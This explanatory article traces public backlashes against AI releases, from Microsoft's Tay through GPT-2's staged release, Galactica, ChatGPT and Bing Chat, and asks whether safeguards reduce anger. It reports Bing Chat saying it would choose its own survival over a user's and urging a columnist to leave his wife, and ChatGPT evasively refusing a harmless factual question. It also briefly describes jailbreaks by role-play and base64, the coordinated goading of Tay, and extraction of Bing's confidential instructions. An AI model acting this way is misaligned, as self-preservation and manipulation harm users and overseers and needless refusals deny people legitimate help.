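# Backlash against AI releases and whether safety measures prevent it

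## What a backlash against an AI release is and what safeguards might do to it

A backlash against an AI release is a strong negative reaction to a new AI system, or to a company's decision about one, that includes demands on the developer or government. Users campaign for the return of an old version, researchers ask for access, campaigners call for bans, and regulators order changes. Complaints that a product is slow or dull are not a backlash unless somebody also wants something done about it. Such reactions go back at least to March 2016, when Microsoft withdrew a chatbot less than a day after launching it. Developers use safeguards to try to stop their systems from doing harm, and they may hope that these also prevent public anger. But a safeguard can make a product safer without reducing anger about it, and its effect on anger is harder to measure than its effect on safety.

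### Releases and safeguards

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data. A release makes a model available to people outside the company through an app, a paid programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests, or a download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access. These are fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, including training data and code. More open access makes outside research easier but also makes the model harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download ("open weights"), users can run it on their own machines and remove its protections.

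Some developers use a staged release, putting out smaller or more restricted versions first and fuller ones later. Others withhold a model, meaning they announce it but refuse or delay general access.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a released model from causing harm. Examples in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) include ordinary platform rules, moderation of training data and outputs, and measures specific to foundation models, such as training them to refuse some requests.

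Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. People rate or compare its answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters mark down insults and dangerous instructions, the model produces fewer of them but still produces some. Users also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block.

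Filters work from outside the model. The simplest is a list of forbidden words. A classifier is a smaller AI system that scores each request or answer for danger and blocks those above a set threshold. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-stage version for chatbots, in which the classifier checks the model's draft reply and the user sees a canned response if the draft looks offensive. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Blocking harmless requests is known as over-refusal.

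Access limits restrict who may use a model, how much and on what terms. A developer can cap the number of requests, admit only approved customers, or keep the model on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this last approach, called structured access, as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), releasing a model gradually also gives the developer more time to spot a flaw, and a flaw in a restricted version may do less damage than the same flaw in a more capable one.

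Before or at release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Published testing does not block anything directly, but it lets outsiders check some of the company's reasoning or object to it.

### Who reacts, and to what

Users complain when a tool they rely on changes or stops working well. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025 and compared posts before and after 35 model releases. After badly received releases, complaints rose about removed features, forced upgrades, unreliable answers, usage limits and outages. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, posts about its models rose from 119 in the 25-day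 window before the release to 2,253 in the 25-day window after it. Much of the anger came from people who wanted to use R1 but could not access it. Some people also objected to its refusals on politically sensitive subjects.

Researchers and developers care more about who can inspect and build on a model. Solaiman describes the central dispute as between openness, which spreads power, and closedness, which limits misuse. A closed model leaves audits to the company that profits from it. Researchers and developers also disagree among themselves. Solaiman cites a survey of language researchers in which about half thought professionals should bear responsibility for misuse of a system they had released.

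The wider public includes people who never use the product but are affected by it, for instance because its output insults them or imitates their work. Campaigners turn these grievances into demands. Governments have legal duties, such as enforcing privacy law or protecting national security, and unlike the other groups, they can order a company to change or withdraw a product.

These are roles, and one person can hold several. They matter because a single measure can satisfy one group and anger another.

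### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and learned from the people who talked to it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that users soon goaded it into praising Hitler and repeating a white supremacist slogan. Tay posted in public under Microsoft's name, so the failure was visible from the start.

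Members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan exchanged screenshots and explained to one another how to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeat whatever they typed. Tay also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer and campaigner against online harassment, who posted a screenshot of the insult to her followers. Microsoft took the bot offline 16 hours after it began talking to users. By then, the account had sent most of the roughly 93,000 tweets that Neff and Nagy counted at the end of April.

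Quinn blamed the design process, writing that engineers had failed if they did not ask how a product could hurt someone. Other critics faulted Microsoft for putting an easily abused bot on a network already known for harassment. Within a day, critics made specific demands. Fortune (2016) listed ideas from the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who thought Microsoft could have blocked certain terms, narrowed the range of replies, or had staff check Tay's posts for the first few days.

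The press as a whole was easier on Microsoft than designers and campaigners were. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, coded 56 news stories from thirteen online newspapers, six of them in Spanish. Of these stories, 40% presented Twitter users as responsible and 17% presented Microsoft as responsible. A third treated Tay itself as the injured party, a sort of baby robot, while only 12% named the women and the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted. The researchers give their collection period as April to November 2016, which would leave out the first week of coverage. Still, the study shows that not everyone blamed Microsoft, and that many journalists repeated the company's own account.

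Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. On Thursday 24 March, a spokesperson blamed Tay's behaviour on a coordinated effort by some users, as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported, and the company said it was "making some adjustments". It also deleted the worst tweets. On Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He still described a coordinated attack but accepted full responsibility for failing to foresee it. Tay came back briefly on 30 March, misbehaved again and went offline for good.

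Tay had some safeguards when it was released. Fortune reported that there were apparently no automated filters on specific terms, but Lee wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested the bot, yet overlooked this one kind of attack. The public saw the results of that oversight, and Lee's post doesn't give enough detail to judge how good the filtering was.

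### Four possible effects of a safeguard

A safeguard can prevent a reaction by preventing the failure that would set it off. Azhar's blocked terms would probably have kept the worst slurs out of Tay's posts, but they would not have caught everything. Dinan and colleagues distinguish generating offensive text, which they name the "Instigator (Tay) effect", from agreeing with a hateful message in words that look harmless. A reply such as "I agree with you!" contains no word that a list could block. Successful prevention is also nearly invisible, because the news doesn't report insults that a chatbot did not post. It may even have a downside if it removes a warning shot, meaning a limited failure that alerts people to a larger danger and may lead them to act.

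A safeguard added after a backlash begins can stop the harm without ending the criticism. Taking Tay offline, the most restrictive access limit possible, stopped its abusive tweets at once, but Neff and Nagy note that one of the sharpest attacks on Microsoft's design appeared after the account had closed. Ending the anger may depend more on an apology or a competing news story.

A safeguard may also shift the backlash from one group to another. Suppose a company keeps a powerful model on its own servers and admits only approved customers. This may satisfy people worried about misuse, but researchers who can no longer examine the model may protest, as may people who dislike seeing so much power in one company. Counting only the reactions of people worried about misuse would make the safeguard look successful.

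Lastly, a safeguard can itself cause a backlash, most obviously by making a system refuse too many requests. Solaiman warns that filters on socially sensitive topics can block all discussion of whole identity groups. Dinan and colleagues add that what counts as safe language varies between cultures and people, which means that any filter setting will seem wrong to some users. Tay prompted a small backlash of this kind when users protested, under the hashtag #JusticeForTay, against what they took to be Microsoft's editing of the bot's replies.

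All four effects can occur in the same release, in different groups or in different weeks.

### Why cause is hard to show

Restricted access, one kind of safeguard, is more common among capable models from famous companies. Solaiman plotted language models released from 2018 to 2022 and found that those with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. A capable model from a famous company attracts more attention, and probably more anger, whatever its safeguards are. Comparisons that ignore this will make safeguards look worse than they are.

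A company's reputation also affects how people react to a release. After xAI released Grok 3, positive and negative posts both took a larger share of the discussion, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues found references to the company's owner, Elon Musk, throughout the themes that grew. Events soon after a release can also distort measurements of the reaction to it. The share of negative posts about Anthropic's models rose by 6.4 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1, but the researchers trace part of that rise to a bug that degraded the model from 28 to 31 August 2025. The bug fell within the 55-day window after the release, so a before-and-after comparison would count its effect as part of the reaction to the release.

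Then there is the matter of which releases anyone remembers. Quiet ones leave little record, and a list of well-known controversies leaves them out by construction. An invented example shows how much damage this does. Imagine 50 releases, 40 with strong safeguards and 10 with weak ones:

| Invented example | Releases | Backlashes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Weak safeguards | 10 | 3 | 30% |

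A journalist who collects the famous controversies over AI releases finds seven, four of which involved strong safeguards. This list can make safeguards look useless or even harmful, but the backlash rate was three times as high among weakly safeguarded releases (3 in 10) as among strongly safeguarded ones (4 in 40). The list gives only the share of backlashes that involved strong safeguards (4 in 7, or 57%), not the share of strongly safeguarded releases that had a backlash. Strongly safeguarded releases make up 80% of the total, so if safeguards made no difference, they would be expected to account for between five and six of the seven controversies rather than four.

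Even the full table does not prove that safeguards work. The numbers are so small that if safeguards had no effect, three or more of the seven backlashes would still fall among the ten weakly safeguarded releases by chance about 13% of the time. The ten might also differ from the forty in other ways, for example by coming from companies that people already distrusted.

Real counts of this kind are rare. The 35 releases that Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied come close, because they include releases that nobody remembers as controversial. The share of negative posts rose by a statistically significant amount after six releases and fell after eight. The largest significant rises followed GPT-3.5 (19.7 points, against a baseline of only 47 posts), DeepSeek R1 (16.0) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (10.3). On this evidence, most releases don't provoke a more negative reaction. But the study covers only Reddit,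 people can post negative comments without demanding anything, and the researchers did not record how strong each model's safeguards were, so we can't use their data to fill in the table above.

Some comparisons are more informative than a list of scandals. Researchers can compare the same product before and after its developer changes a safeguard. The company and its reputation stay roughly constant, though other things may change in the same week, and people may object to the change itself. Researchers can also compare similar products released close together with different safeguards. Tay has a partial match in XiaoIce, an older Microsoft chatbot built on related technology, which by Lee's count some 40 million people in China were using without a comparable disaster. Neff and Nagy point out that the Chinese networks were less public and that Twitter had a known culture of harassment and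 pranks. This comparison therefore suggests that setting matters a great deal, but it cannot isolate the effect of filters. Randomised experiments, in which chance decides who reads about a safeguard, remove these rival explanations, but they measure survey answers rather than whether people organise.

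## GPT-2 and the decision to hold it back, 2019

Almost three years after Tay, OpenAI provoked a backlash by declining to release a model. The San Francisco research company, which had started as a non-profit, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. In the best-known sample, a user supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued the story and invented a biologist from La Paz. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that on familiar topics such as Brexit about half the attempts were reasonable.

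### What OpenAI released, and when

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It kept back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, because it feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was the right one. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

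The fullest inside account is Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff played with the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had made deepfakes for text. Some people told him not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. By about the start of 2019, Cameron was using it to write fake news about Theresa May, and the samples alarmed his colleagues.

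Fear of misuse was only one of OpenAI's motives. Cameron also described the decision as symbolic, because researchers would one day need to be careful about what they published and OpenAI wanted them to start practising early. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a related system. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to shape the discussion first.

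In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release" for GPT-2 and said it would study the effects of each stage.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Small enough for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
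| 20 August | 774 million | Partners and other researchers had studied possible misuse |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more convincing than the 774-million model's, and no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### What the backlash was about

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, while academic language researchers were largely negative. Some of the researchers thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype.

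The most forceful accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity came from the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar. She accused the company of using claims that the model was "too dangerous to release" as clickbait, according to a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, carried by Zeus News. OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists before the announcement, and their stories appeared alongside it. The Guardian told readers in one headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. OpenAI's announcement had not called the model too dangerous to release, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later described a headline with that phrase as "overwrought". The Next Web blamed journalists as well as the company, because the headlines were shallower than much of the reporting.

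Lipton thought both sides had a point. OpenAI's staff often talked about misuse and may well have been worried, but the company also had a habit of winning wide coverage for immature work. Shevlane's interviews support the claim that staff were worried, although they record employees' later accounts of their own motives. They don't refute the claim about publicity. A company that wants a public debate needs publicity just as much as one that wants investors, so the press campaign fits either motive. Shevlane adds that a developer who warns of a new danger is also claiming to have made something new. Researchers who care about credit will therefore tend to hear a boast, whatever the developer intends. The problem arose again when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

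GPT-2 applied a familiar method at a larger scale, and it improved on earlier results slightly on some tasks and greatly on others. Lipton called it science as usual, a result that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. One researcher joked about a test on Wikipedia articles in which GPT-2 had improved the record by only 0.8 points, from 18.3 to 17.5. The test measures perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a lower score is better. But on LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to follow a longer passage, GPT-2 cut the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6, compared with roughly 1 to 2 for people.

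The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms without a rigorous risk assessment, and had let journalists try the full model before academics could, so nobody outside the company could check how dangerous it was. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. No software maker could fix society's exposure to fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. EFF asked the company to give academics the full model, and warned that other corporate laboratories might copy its secrecy.

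Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a broader case for releasing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, he argued, whereas people who know about Photoshop doubt a strange photograph. He therefore thought the best defence against fake text was for everyone to see how easily a machine can write it. Releasing the model would also let others verify OpenAI's results. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible, but asked OpenAI to commit to a release date.

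Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. During the American dispute over net neutrality, somebody had flooded a regulator with comments in favour of repeal, which were recognisable as fake because their wording was nearly identical. A model like GPT-2 could write each comment differently at almost no cost. Zelikman argued that public awareness would be a weak defence because people can't do without written language, even if they can learn to doubt photographs. He conceded that governments and large companies could build their own versions, but still thought the field should practise caution on a model with limited dangers before it faced a worse one.

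Howard saw merit in both positions and wrote in his essay that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. He compared sudden publication to revealing a software flaw before anyone can prepare for it, which made a delay of a few months attractive. But he estimated that training such a model would cost about $50,000 on rented machines, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. A foreign government could easily afford this, unlike many of the people who might build defences.

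### Whose job is it to prevent harm?

Shevlane traces much of the anger to a disagreement about how scientists should relate to the rest of society, on which he found four competing views. Staged release is based on the idea that researchers can reduce harm by choosing what to publish and when, and that they should watch how people use one version before publishing the next.

Some researchers held that their job was to produce knowledge and that knowledge is good for society. A senior industry researcher told Shevlane that he could not think of a model that would do more harm than good. Shevlane objects that a trained model is a working tool as well as a finding, and that researchers admit they understand little of what its parameters do.

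Others saw public excitement as a danger to science. If laboratories exaggerate their progress, the disappointment that follows may reduce funding. This helps explain why some researchers who accepted the decision to withhold GPT-2 were still angry that OpenAI had taken the story to the press.

Another group wanted society to share in the decision. The software company Salesforce appealed to this idea when it published a rival model, saying it had sought review from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. Shevlane found that the members took no part in the review. The partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions and made no recommendation, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

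The most common view was that governments and users determine what a technology does, so researchers can do little about misuse. Salesforce's researchers made a more careful version of this argument. They estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, while adapting a published model called BERT to a new task cost about $3. They argued that control should not focus on a model's original developer, because anyone can cheaply adapt the model once it is published. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in costs, arguing that if few people can afford to train a model but almost anyone can afford to adapt one, the developer gives up its main chance to influence use when it publishes the weights. OpenAI's argument is stronger when fewer people can train the model themselves, and in 2019 outsiders soon tested how many could.

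### The attempts to reproduce GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several organisations chose to follow its schedule. Hugging Face, a language-software company, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI overstated the danger but held back its larger model out of respect for colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but withheld the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. If he was right, the controversy over OpenAI withholding GPT-2 helped persuade NVIDIA to withhold its own model.

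A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI only partly cooperated. In May it announced Grover, a model built to write fake news, and withheld the largest version from the public. But it published the training code and sent the largest model to researchers who asked by email, after its lead author looked them up on Google. The team also built detectors from the same models to support its claim that researchers need access to a dangerous system to defend against it.

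Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and explained the risk of disinformation in detail, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded him at once with a different argument. The researcher conceded that this model would probably do little harm, but said that AI developers needed a norm of letting one another be cautious. Leahy's model later proved weaker than he had thought, but he wrote in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that releasing it would still undermine his message.

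The arrangement broke down on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy whose test scores generally fell between those of OpenAI's two largest models. They had used about $500,000 of free computing from Google, but they hadn't needed most of it, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could make the copy for under $10,000. In September Salesforce released a slightly larger model that let users choose a style of writing, such as that of a conspiracy forum.

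Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2. One defector can end such a safeguard. If ten groups can reproduce a model and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35% (0.9^10).

OpenAI's restrictions also gave people reasons to build their own versions. The Grover team had asked for access but was offered a limited demonstration of a smaller version, so it built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. Leahy said that the mystery around the model made copying it more attractive. Google had a commercial reason to help, because GPT-2 copies showed off its specialised chips. Wider access for researchers might have removed some of these motives, but it also carried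 the risk of a leak. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* (2023) reported that the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had shared with researchers, leaked onto 4chan in 2023.

### What OpenAI found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI and four university partners studied the models between releases. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result does not show how convincing the model's average output was.

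In a later Cornell survey, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last doubling in size had added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Staged release was supposed to produce this kind of evidence.

Detection worked less well. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a usable system might need 99.9% or more. The difference matters because people write most of the text online. If one text in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag 95 machine-written texts and 495 human ones out of 10,000. About five in six of its flags would be false. If the detector were right 99.9% of the time on both kinds of text, about one in eleven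 would be false.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it this way. It had seen some people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but found no sign that they had written code or instructions.

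### Did staged release reduce the anger?

The decision to withhold GPT-2 created most of the backlash. Google had published BERT in full months earlier, and language researchers had simply started using it. If OpenAI had done the same, nobody could have complained about unequal access or a misused security term, and the charge of hype would have been much weaker. There is little sign that a full release would have angered people worried about fake news instead, and much of the public alarm in February followed from OpenAI's own warning.

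The later stages of the release probably softened the criticism. From May, OpenAI had a plan for further releases, close to what Zhang had wanted, and it gave a few outside groups the access that EFF had demanded for academics in general. By August, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, was applauding the gradual approach in MIT Technology Review, though he still questioned "all the fanfare". But nobody measured the criticism month by month, and people may have lost interest.

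The lack of known misuse is evidence of safety only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed misuse. A few hundred fake comments in varied wording would have been easy to miss, and the company said that it could not be aware of every threat. The full model does seem to have added little danger by November, since the 774-million-parameter version had been public for over two months and wrote almost equally convincing text. But the record doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February, when fewer people knew what such models could do. It also doesn't show that the delay prevented anything, because GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI also wanted to make caution normal before models became more dangerous, and that aim did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. There is some evidence that this worked, as Google and Microsoft withheld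 the weights of new language models in early 2020, at least partly over concerns about risk.

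## Galactica, ChatGPT and Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a language model called Galactica on 15 November 2022, with open weights and a free public demo. The release angered researchers, as OpenAI's decision to hold back a model had in 2019, and Meta took the demo down on the third day. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts and references, but it stayed online and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, which Meta had not used on Galactica. The two products also differed in how their makers described them, who used them and which company released them, so the comparison doesn't show that safety training made the difference.

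### Galactica's three days online

Meta's researchers built Galactica to help scientists cope with the volume of published work. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 48 million papers and other documents, along with code, reference works and scientific databases. The researchers chose this material carefully because models trained on the open internet pick up its falsehoods and prejudices. On a test of recalling equations, Galactica scored 68.2%, against 49.0% for the then-latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

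Galactica's developers marked each citation in the training text with special symbols, so that the model learned to predict, without looking papers up, which paper an author would cite at that point. They wanted to see how much knowledge a model could hold in its weights alone, and they acknowledged that such a model may blend separate pieces of information. Blending is one way a language model can cite a convincing but nonexistent paper, an error known as hallucination.

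Meta advertised Galactica as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopaedia articles and annotate molecules. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that from a short text Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Within hours, scientists were posting Galactica's mistakes. MIT Technology Review, quoted in the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), reported that Galactica made up papers, sometimes attributing them to real authors, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about the speed of light. Other users asked for text on the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass, and Galactica produced it. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) called these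 testers adversarial. But Galactica also invented references when people used it for the task Meta had advertised, so hostile testing explains only part of the problem.

Galactica had safeguards. Its demo carried four warnings about hallucination and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator Reportedly Produced Inaccurate and Harmful Content*, blocked queries about some topics and groups of people. Taylor and colleagues had also tested the model for prejudice by showing it pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would favour the more stereotyped sentence 50% of the time. Galactica favoured it 60.5% of the time, GPT-3 67.2%, and OPT, an earlier Meta model, 69.5%. Galactica also produced toxic continuations of text much less often than the other models.

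On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT. The researchers called this performance low and wrote that real applications would need some way of verifying what a model produced, but they released the demo without one. Galactica was less offensive than its rivals by Meta's measures but still failed publicly, mostly on accuracy, which its filter did not address.

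On 17 November Meta announced that it had "paused" the demo. The weights stayed available, so this removed only the easiest way to use the model. LeCun wrote in a comment under Gelman's post that the small team behind the model had made the decision itself because it was so distraught at the reaction, and that neither management nor the public relations department had ordered the withdrawal.

### What ChatGPT did differently

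OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The company had low expectations. Several staff members told Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that they saw the release as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and did not want to oversell it. OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT could admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests, but warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and that this would be hard to fix.

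OpenAI first trained ChatGPT with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate written conversations where people had played both the user and the assistant. It then used RLHF. OpenAI also ran a separate classifier to catch some unsafe content, which makes it harder to attribute ChatGPT's better behavior to RLHF alone.

ChatGPT was more polite than Galactica but still unreliable, and it too invented references. Users got round its refusals by asking it to play a character or by writing requests in base64, a code that makes ordinary text look like random letters and digits. Its training could also make it evasive, as when it declined to say whether men are on average taller than women.

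ChatGPT also faced a backlash, although it was scattered. On 5 December 2022, the programmers' site Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because they were often wrong but looked right, and volunteers could not check them fast enough. New York City's education department blocked it on school networks in January 2023, citing cheating and accuracy. Both acted to protect their own institutions and did not ask OpenAI to withdraw the product, which people elsewhere kept using.

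| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 15 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| Described as | A tool that could write scientific papers and articles | A research preview for collecting feedback |
| Training after the main stage | None; some example tasks mixed into the main stage | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF |
| Other safeguards | Warnings and a filter on some topics | Warnings and a moderation classifier |
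| Prominent failures | Invented papers, offensive articles | Invented facts, jailbreaks, evasive answers |
| Outcome | Demo withdrawn on the third day | Stayed online |

### Was it the RLHF?

RLHF probably explains some of the difference in offensive output. A base model, trained only to continue text, will treat a request for an article praising antisemitism as a title and write the article. A model trained on human ratings has learned to refuse such requests because raters prefer refusals. Ross Taylor, Galactica's first author, gave a similar explanation a year later. He wrote that his team of eight had been overstretched and had released "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). They had hoped to collect scientists' questions and use them for later training, including RLHF.

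Training on human ratings explains less well why people reacted differently to false statements. In OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT, the model on which it based ChatGPT's training method, made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that relied on a supplied text. But a version that had been through only the supervised step made up information even less often. Human raters can easily spot a rude reply but may not notice that a confident one is wrong, in which case the training rewards the confidence.

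OpenAI released another model, text-davinci-003, to software developers in the same week as ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported on launch day that its predecessor, text-davinci-002, had learned from human demonstrations and highly rated samples, while the new model used full RLHF. Developers noticed an improvement, but the public hardly noticed the model, so RLHF was evidently not enough to make a model famous. ChatGPT also had a simple chat window and was free, and most of the people who tried it had never used a modern language model.

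The way each company described its product also mattered. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica was "absolutely a research project", released quietly, and that the public had suddenly expected a finished product for writing papers. She conceded that Meta had misjudged those expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use. She didn't mention that Meta had helped raise them, since LeCun had told people that Galactica would write a paper. Both products carried warnings about false output, so warnings alone can't explain the different reception. Galactica's errors contradicted the way Meta had promoted it, while ChatGPT's were consistent with what OpenAI had said about it.

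Another possible explanation is that the products had different audiences. Galactica's first users were scientists, who could recognise a fake reference in their own field and had reason to fear a flood of them. Many people used ChatGPT for poems, jokes, letters and short programs, where mistakes are harmless or soon noticed. The Stack Overflow ban is good evidence for this explanation, because it involved the same product in a different setting. When ChatGPT's answers reached a community of experts that depended on accuracy, the experts reacted much as scientists had reacted to Galactica, despite the RLHF.

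Meta's researchers attributed more of the backlash to the company's reputation. LeCun said that some of the harshest critics had never tried Galactica, that their hostility reflected prejudice against anything connected with Meta, and that some had accused his colleagues of bad intentions. He compared their complaints to banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. Gelman replied that Meta had invited the public to find weaknesses, and that typing in an ugly prompt was a legitimate way to find one. He also thought it unfair to blame critics for the developers' decision to withdraw Galactica.

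Meta did have less goodwill. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 had drawn heavy bad press that summer for replies that were sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial, according to Fortune (2023). Yet Meta left BlenderBot 3 online, which shows that the company's reputation alone did not determine whether a model was withdrawn. Withdrawal also depends on how much criticism the developer is willing to tolerate, and Galactica's eight researchers had little reason to tolerate it for long because they were exhausted and had no product to sell.

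These explanations can all be true, and two launches are too few to show how much each one mattered. The evidence best fits the view that RLHF prevented some outputs that would have embarrassed OpenAI in screenshots, while modest claims and a less demanding audience made people more forgiving of the errors that remained. ChatGPT was also more useful to more people, which gave them a reason to tolerate its errors.

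Because of the backlash against Galactica, Meta required researchers to apply for access to its next major language model, LLaMA, which it released in February 2023. Asked why access was restricted, LeCun said that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face" and claimed the model would destroy the fabric of society. LLaMA was leaked on 4chan about a week after its release, which let people get it without applying.

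### Bing Chat, February 2023

ChatGPT's success set off a race to add chatbots to search engines. Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 and began admitting people from a waiting list. The new Bing's chatbot, code-named Sydney, ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and could search the web and use what it found in its replies.

Users soon published conversations in which Bing Chat became hostile. It insisted to one person that the year was 2022 and told him he had not been a good user. It told Marvin von Hagen, a German student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On 16 February The New York Times printed a roughly two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for the columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Unlike Tay's posts, these replies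 were private until users shared them, but they still reached front pages.

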